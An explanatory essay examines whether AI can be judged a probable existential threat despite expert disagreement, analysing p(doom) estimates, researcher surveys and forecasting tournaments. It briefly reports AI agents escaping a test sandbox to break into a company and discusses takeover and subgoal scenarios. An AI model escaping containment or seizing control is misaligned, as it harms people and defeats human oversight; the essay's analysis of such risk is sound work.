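# Can AI be judged a probable existential threat when experts disagree?

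## The question and what its terms mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. The subject moved from academic writing into public policy during the 2020s, as AI systems improved quickly and some of the scientists who had made them possible began to warn about where the work was heading. Other scientists, with much the same training and evidence, think the danger is remote or imaginary. Individual estimates of the probability, informally called p(doom), range from near zero to near certainty. The question is whether a citizen or a government can judge the threat probable when experts disagree this much.

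The researchers who founded the present approach to AI are themselves divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI. A CBS News profile of Bengio is titled *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). In October 2026 he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. But LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

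The three men would still disagree, at least in part, even if they agreed on all the facts. Neither Hinton nor LeCun disputes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Hinton points to the episode as something that people dismissed as science fiction a few years ago. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked, that the "sandboxes" meant to hold them were leaky, and that such failures are "totally preventable".

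### What the number is a number for

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The second covers outcomes in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but AI systems hold power that people can never take back. In forecasting studies that estimate AI risk, a global catastrophe is the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive.

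Suppose an AI system helps a terrorist group make a virus that kills a billion people, roughly one in eight, in two years, after which the survivors rebuild. That is a global catastrophe but not extinction, and because humanity recovers, it is not an existential catastrophe either. Now suppose that AI systems gradually take over the running of companies, ministries and armies until no human decision can reverse the process, and nobody dies. That is an existential catastrophe, but a forecaster counting global catastrophes would leave it out because nobody died. A person could consistently put the probability of global catastrophe from AI at 8%, existential catastrophe at 5% and extinction at 1%. Existential catastrophe must be at least as probable as extinction, because it includes extinction. A journalist who reported the 8% as the chance that AI "wipes us out" would overstate this person's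 estimate of extinction eightfold.

Estimates also need a time period and often a condition, both of which are easily lost when people repeat them. For example, Constantin gives Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Fortune applies the same range to the time after the development of superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that when the BBC asked Hinton about a chance of more than 10%, potentially within a decade, he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%.

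These are different claims. Take someone who gives 15% on the condition that superintelligence arrives, and who thinks there is a 40% chance of its arriving within ten years. If superintelligence is the only route to disaster, that person's figure for the decade is at most 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%, and it is lower still if the disaster would take some years to follow. (The word "superintelligence" itself now needs care. President Trump wants AI in general to go by that name, and Hinton's retort, in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, was that you cannot make it smarter than people by calling it so.)

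Two more of Hinton's numbers are in circulation. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an essay in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. "Independent" presumably means his view before he allows for what his colleagues think. If so, the gap between that figure and his public range measures how far he defers to them, which means moving his degree of belief towards theirs because of who they are and not because of their arguments. In the headline of an interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Hinton gives a figure of 1%, which he had called foolish. The headline doesn't state a period or condition for the figure, so it is a poor basis for any conclusion.

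Two estimates can also seem to contradict each other only because they cover different periods. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). A person could accept that and also accept Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% over several decades. Huang does reject Hinton's figure, but his stated reason is that no research supports it.

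A p(doom) given alone also does not show which cause of catastrophe the speaker had in mind. Hinton distinguishes the risk from the technology itself from the risk of people using it with bad intent. A system that poses the first risk is usually called misaligned AI, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton's worry that a system "may derive subgoals" that lead it to want to get rid of people, with no bad actor involved. Someone who thinks misalignment unlikely may still give a substantial probability of AI catastrophe because of terrorists or dictators.

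### Credence, and events that happen once

Huang criticized Hinton by saying that a claim does not become scientific just because a scientist makes it, and he is right on that point. Geo News accurately describes the 10% as Hinton's assessment of an uncertain future risk, not a probability that anyone has established by testing. Such an assessment is called a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in an event is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones.

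Treating probability as credence allows a one-off event to have one. Human extinction can happen at most once, so it would have no probability if the word meant only the frequency of an outcome over many repetitions. People often form credences about unrepeatable events. In 2015, for example, forecasters gave odds on whether Greece would leave the euro, although no country had ever left. They could look to looser comparisons, such as failed negotiations in general or states that had withdrawn from international agreements. A single 10% forecast can't be checked against a single outcome, but one can collect a forecaster's 10% forecasts about hundreds of unrelated events and see whether about a tenth of those events happened.

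Credences must also be consistent with each other. Someone who puts extinction at 10% must put survival at 90%, and cannot rate "a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone" as more likely than "somebody builds a superintelligence". But a person can hold perfectly consistent credences without any basis for them, so the statement "one can assign a probability to AI catastrophe" is true but rather weak. Even the best-known critics of such estimates, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accept it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, but they object to these estimates because the estimates lack support.

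Hinton does not claim much support for his 10% estimate. He told the BBC that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, and he told the Guardian, as quoted by Common Dreams, that the point of giving numbers "is to say this is a serious risk." On that account, the 10% is more a warning than a measurement. It would be a mistake to multiply it by eight billion lives and present the product as a finding, though Hinton may be sincere and may be right that the risk is serious.

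The risk from a danger that people create is hard to separate from what people do about it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike without considering human action, and then ask how much a deflection programme would lower it. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because there is no AI without human action, and companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making them sell. Any estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about how people will behave. Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it but are not putting in nearly enough effort. LeCun told reporters in Seoul that developing AI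 is safer than building jet aircraft, provided that developers set proper safety standards, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The two men may disagree partly about how well companies and governments will behave, and a Turing Award does not make someone an authority on that question.

### Three readings of "probable"

In ordinary use and in civil court, "probable" means more likely than not, which is a credence above 50%. Hinton's private assessment meets that standard, though the range he gives publicly does not.

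People who argue about policy usually apply a lower threshold and ask whether the threat is likely enough to be a top priority. Hinton illustrates this with a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. His critics Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society, but they deny that anyone has shown the chance to be 10%.

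The weakest version of the claim is that the danger from AI is not negligible, unlike the danger of alien invasion, which governments do not plan for. How small a chance counts as negligible depends on what is at stake. A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to eighty million expected deaths, far more than from most dangers governments spend money to prevent.

A person whose credence in existential catastrophe is 15% should say no when asked whether the threat is more likely than not, but yes when asked whether it is a top priority or more than negligible. The answer to the title question can therefore depend on how the question is read, even when the evidence is the same. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, offered 15% as a sign of her optimism about technology. She presumably took the number to mean "probably not", whereas someone with Hinton's bus in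 mind would take it to mean an emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their threshold near one in 7,000.

### What experts would have to agree on

Expert consensus is agreement on a claim by nearly all the people competent to judge it. This definition is useful only once the claim is specified. Experts might agree that an AI catastrophe is possible, on how likely it is, or that it deserves priority over other uses of money and political effort. They can agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others.

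Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In that case, they suppose, roughly 100 out of 100 scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. This is a believable guess, not a poll result. Even if the scientists had all agreed that the risk was "substantial", they might have given widely different probabilities of such a war by 1980.

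Experts disagree less about whether an AI takeover is possible than their tone suggests. LeCun calls a takeover science fiction, and one reason he gave in Seoul is that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity. Hinton can accept that, since he is warning about systems that do not yet exist. LeCun also argues that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so an all-powerful AI cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. This does contradict Hinton, but by itself it rules out only a sudden takeover, not a slow one.

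Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, which is what surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about. Whether the risk should be a priority is a separate question. More than 300 AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contains no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sign it in good faith. Two officials who both put the risk at 2% might still disagree about policy if one thought that restricting AI development would lower it and the other, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thought that restriction would probably raise it. The lack of consensus on likelihood is therefore a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to assert "more likely than not", but much less of one for a government that only has to decide whether the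 danger is more than negligible.

### Two opposed answers

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that readers can reach a judgement even though experts disagree, and should do so by directly assessing the arguments on both sides. They think the quality of the arguments is mostly evident on examination, and that the stronger arguments point to grave danger. They consider it less important to explain why experts still disagree, and attribute the disagreement to the field's immaturity.

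Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a probability has no authority by itself, and that existing estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are guesses because they are based on neither comparable past events nor a tested theory. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess does not provide one.

Both pairs want readers to judge the reasons behind a probability estimate, rather than rely on the number or count how many famous people agree with it. They disagree about what those reasons can establish. Yudkowsky and Soares think a careful reader can reason from general premises about intelligence and goals to a confident conclusion about something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think that when forecasters write down this kind of reasoning, it is the same speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent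 machines, and that attaching a percentage to it adds nothing.

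## What surveys of AI researchers show

A survey can put the same question to thousands of researchers whom no journalist has interviewed. The longest-running one comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, and the figures newspapers give for what "AI researchers" think about human extinction often originate in one of these rounds.

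### The AI Impacts series

In autumn 2023, Grace's team invited about 20,000 people to take its survey. They were everyone the team could find contact details for who had recently published at five conferences or in one journal. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only two of those conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics of the survey, 2,778 people (15%) took part, and the team paid respondents to keep the response rate up.

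The survey had three versions of its main question about catastrophe, and each respondent got one at random. Respondents who got the general version estimated the probability that future progress in AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The second version asked about the same outcome, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version. The outcome in all three is broader than extinction and very close to an existential catastrophe.

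*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,321 people answered the general version in 2023. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents. On the general version of the question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

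| Round | Respondents | Median probability of catastrophe | Year by which AI has a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (for "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a different question, which AI Impacts has kept in later surveys as a check. Respondents give probabilities for five long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at everything, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median was 5% for "extremely bad" and 20% for "extremely good".

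### One set of answers, several headlines

The 2024 results include a mean of about 18%, a median of 10% and a share of 51%. These figures describe the same people but give quite different impressions.

If ten researchers answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 75%, their mean would be 18.3%, as in the real survey, and their median would be 10%. A newspaper could accurately report that researchers on average see nearly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, that the typical researcher says one in ten, or that most researchers (six of the ten) put the chance at 10% or lower. Six also put it at 10% or higher, since two answered exactly 10%. If the researcher who answered 75% had not responded, the mean would have been 12% and the median would still have been 10%.

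The median can mislead too, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If hardly anyone says 7% or 8%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% already did, depending on the question. So the doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 may reflect a fairly small change of opinion, and the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

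None of these numbers supports the claim that researchers think catastrophe is more likely than not. Only 26% of the 2024 respondents put the probability at 25% or higher, so at most 26% can have put it above 50%. But about half put it at 10% or higher, and Hinton says nobody would board a bus at a 10% risk.

Optimists and pessimists also overlap in the outcomes they consider possible. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

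### Who did not answer

In the 2024 round, the 51% who gave a probability of 10% or more were about 760 people, out of nearly 20,000 whom AI Impacts had invited. If worried researchers are more willing than others to spend 15 minutes on such a survey, the results overstate how worried the field is, and a bigger sample would not correct the bias.

Grace thinks a large bias of this kind is unlikely. Invitees cannot tell from the invitation that the survey deals with extinction, and 95% of those who answered a first question in 2023 finished, so few can have quit because the subject came up. She tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations and saw no systematic effect on the response rate. She did find that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and that those who did respond gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, which would make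 the published figures too low. She also concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and that she knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked people who had declined the 2024 survey why they had done so, only twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

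Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the topic. The 2023 survey asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Since the median stays the same without campaigners, they cannot have produced it.

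This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it raises a doubt about how much the 5% figure reflects expertise. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, it could be what an educated person says when asked about something alarming and unfamiliar. Grace reports that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so at least the worry does not disappear with more thought.

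*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the general AI Impacts question. According to the paper, these answers probably echo the models' training data, which include published polls of experts, so the models may be partly repeating AI Impacts' results rather than giving an independent estimate.

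### What the wording does

AI Impacts has always asked about full automation in two ways, and the answers have never been consistent. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimate the same for every *occupation*. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

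Nobody knows why the gap is so large. Grace and colleagues, who found a similar one in 2023, suggest several possible causes. The question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations does not. The occupations question also follows questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may make the obstacles more vivid. Or people may give the date when they expect employers to actually replace everyone, although the question is only about when this becomes feasible. The answer format also affects the forecasts. Respondents who named the year in which the "every task" milestone would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

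If a change of wording can move a forecast date by half a century, estimates of the probability of extinction might be just as sensitive to wording. Grace replies that AI Impacts has tested this too, and that all four of its questions about catastrophe had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. That is somewhat reassuring, but the question with the 10% median was about human inability to control AI. Catastrophe through loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than AI catastrophe in general, for which the median was 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted himself. But as a group they gave the narrower outcome a higher probability, probably because the question about it describes how the disaster would happen, which makes it easier to imagine.

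A more radical change of format had a far bigger effect. In an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to state the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format. This suggests that someone who writes "5%" may only mean "very unlikely". Grace doubts this, arguing that a person whose real estimate is one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has been observed only once. Both points are fair, but AI Impacts could test this directly by giving some of its own respondents the "1 in X" format.

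It is also unclear whether AI researchers are good at predicting AI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in research, not in forecasting. In 2023 the respondents expected it to take 22 years for an AI system to be able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This may still fall short of an AI system doing it alone, but the forecast looks much too slow. That does not show whether the respondents' estimate of the danger is too low or too high.

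Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects instead that framing the question in terms of extinction itself promotes the fear. The article connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has no reason to please her funders. Her reply answers the charge of slanting the results, but not the milder charge that people who worry about extinction will choose to ask about it, and that their question then shapes how the public discusses AI.

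### Insiders and specialists

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because AI Impacts finds respondents through papers published at certain conferences, and these companies have been publishing less and less there.

In the autumn of 2026 several such people gave their own estimates. The L.A. Times reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. (The L.A. Times summary of the article gives the period as "this decade", which is about six years shorter.) Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, which he calls an absurdly high number. *Will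 AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gives no figure but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

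Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they cover different periods and conditions. They also come from people who chose to speak. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of the leading companies and has published 12 of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it found the interviewees through its own contacts, that mainly people with something to say agreed, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

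Some people with similar experience reject the whole exercise. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, to avoid "the nature of religious arguments". Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, disputes one of the standard scenarios. He says that making a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that it fails if any of these is wrong. An anonymous survey of a random sample of the companies' research staff would show whether Irving or Khlaaf is closer to the typical view there.

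Self-selection affects surveys of people who work on the risk even more clearly. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were attending that year's Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, far above the medians of 5% and 10% among conference authors. Someone who thought the risk was one in a thousand would probably have chosen another career. But people who study a danger full-time could just as plausibly understand it better than people who don't.

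Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to explain such differences by surveying 111 AI experts, with a response rate of about 10%. Field asked how familiar they were with the main ideas of AI safety and what they thought of the arguments. The answers fell into two clusters, one from experts who see AI as a tool that people can control and the other from experts who see it as an agent that may escape control. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to AI safety ideas, and those who knew these ideas least were also the least concerned.

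Reading more about AI risk may change the minds of unconcerned researchers, but the correlation between familiarity and concern does not show this. It would look the same if people first became worried and then read about what worried them. Knowing a theory's vocabulary also does not show that the theory is true. People who can explain what a trine is (an angle between two planets in a horoscope) are presumably more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who can explain radiative forcing are presumably more likely to worry about global warming, yet only climate science is sound. Determining which of Field's clusters is right requires examining the arguments themselves.

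The AI Impacts data also suggest that familiarity with the subject has a modest effect among researchers in general, since those who had hardly thought about it had the same median answer as everyone else.

### Other questions, other answers

A survey larger than those by AI Impacts seems at first to contradict them. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

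The results are compatible, because the team asked people to name their greatest worry, while AI Impacts asks how probable one particular outcome is. A researcher may be nearly certain that AI is already flooding the internet with lies and also think it has a 10% chance of ending human control of the world. She may well name the lies as her greatest worry. Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey show the same pattern. Their median probability of catastrophe was 10%, and Portfolio reports that 83% of them thought the spread of false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The London survey also had a response rate of 4%, so non-response is at least as much of a problem there. The 3% figure does show that existential risk is seldom a researcher's greatest worry.

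*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a set of questions, see how the group replied, and answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five. This 10% threshold is easy to confuse with the AI Impacts median.

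"Catastrophic" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas in the forecasting studies "global catastrophe" means the death of one in ten. The financial threshold doesn't require any deaths. So an expert could agree with all 18 judgements and still put the probability of existential catastrophe close to zero.

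The 18 figures also can't be combined into a total. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 10%. For this reason, the researchers warned against adding up the figures, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). But NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm from AI, as though they had made a single estimate. The study is useful evidence that specialists in AI risk expect serious harm soon and think ordinary precautions would prevent much of it.

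In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The survey was almost certainly one that the news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted to halt it temporarily, a total of 54.9%.

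Cybernews had only 103 respondents. Even with a perfectly random sample, the margin of error on the 54.9% would be nearly ten points in either direction, so the true share could be below half. In the AI Impacts round of December 2024, 34% of respondents preferred slower progress, 34% faster progress and 29% the current speed. Researchers may have changed their minds after the incidents of summer 2026, or Cybernews may have reached different people with a different question. The two surveys are not far apart on the risk itself. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. But asked to name the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse by people and only 20.4% chose misaligned AI.

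### What experts have signed together

Experts can also show agreement by signing a joint statement. Scientists and company leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability. According to NDTV, the company leaders included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Signing did not commit their companies to stop building more powerful systems.

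The surveys show the same kind of limited agreement. Most researchers, including many who think catastrophe is unlikely, agree that AI safety deserves more work. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 72% of respondents wanted more research on it, but they were evenly split on whether AI should advance faster or slower, and their estimates of the danger varied enormously.

Experts find it harder to avoid their differences when they write at greater length. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which Bengio chaired, calls the future course of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain". It says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and what would make it safer. They could publish a single text because they recorded these disagreements instead of trying to settle them.

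## What forecasting tournaments and structured debates show

Survey respondents spend a few minutes on the question of extinction and never have to answer anyone who disagrees. The Forecasting Research Institute instead gave forecasters months to argue about the danger and rewarded them for arguing well.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Only some of the experts specialized in AI, and others worked on dangers such as nuclear war and pathogens.

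Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The institute then mixed the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, participants read what another team had written and could revise their forecasts again. In an ordinary forecasting contest, participants have a motive to keep useful information to themselves. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that this tournament rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy, so participants did well by writing reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

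Forecasting contests normally use a scoring rule, a formula that grades probability forecasts against what happened. A common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. In that case, a 20% forecast scores (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and an 80% forecast scores 0.04, with lower scores being better. Scoring rules are no use for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because most of the participants will be dead by then and, if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

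For such questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends for topics "that resist objective scoring". Forecasters predict each other's judgements and score higher the closer they come. If the group's median turns out to be 2%, a forecaster who guessed 3% beats one who guessed 15%. The method is meant to make forecasters think carefully about the question itself, because they have to work out what other careful people will conclude. But it can also reward knowing what the others believe. Someone convinced that the risk was 20% would have scored best by predicting, correctly, that everyone else would say 2%.

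The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the institute's research director. The AI experts differed far more among themselves. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a forty-eightfold range, so at least a quarter of them gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster.

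Few people changed their minds, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the whole tournament. One possible reason is that the experts and superforecasters came from different social circles. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested another reason, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. A couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not be enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

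### The search for a crux

Alexander's explanation could be tested, and in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone. The project, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

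Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than usual, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for a million years. A permanent but bloodless takeover by AI systems would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

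More time and reading did not bring the two groups to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute also doubts that they misunderstood each other, because each could summarize the other's arguments well. But a reader of its post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first claim in the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission is serious because the two sides disagree about whether disaster or survival depends on a long chain of events.

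Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring two disagreeing people closer together. The institute mostly wanted questions that would be answered by 2030. It compared candidates by their "value of information", meaning how much the answer would change a person's belief on average, weighting each possible answer by how likely the person thought it was.

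In the full report's example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to her current one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). A yes would move her estimate by 18.8 points and a no by 4.7, so on average she expects it to move by about 7.5 points. An answer that would transform her view would add very little to this average if she thought it almost impossible.

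The institute also calculated how much each answer would widen or narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant, because a question that changes one person's mind may not bring the two closer together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the question is whether testers will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if testers find it | Risk if they don't |
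|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 25% | 29% | 19% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |

The gap between the two is now 24 points. It would grow to 26 if testers found the ability and shrink to 18.5 if they didn't. If the chance of finding it is 40%, halfway between the two guesses, the expected gap is 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 18.5, or 21.5 points. Answering the question would therefore narrow the gap by 2.5 points on average.

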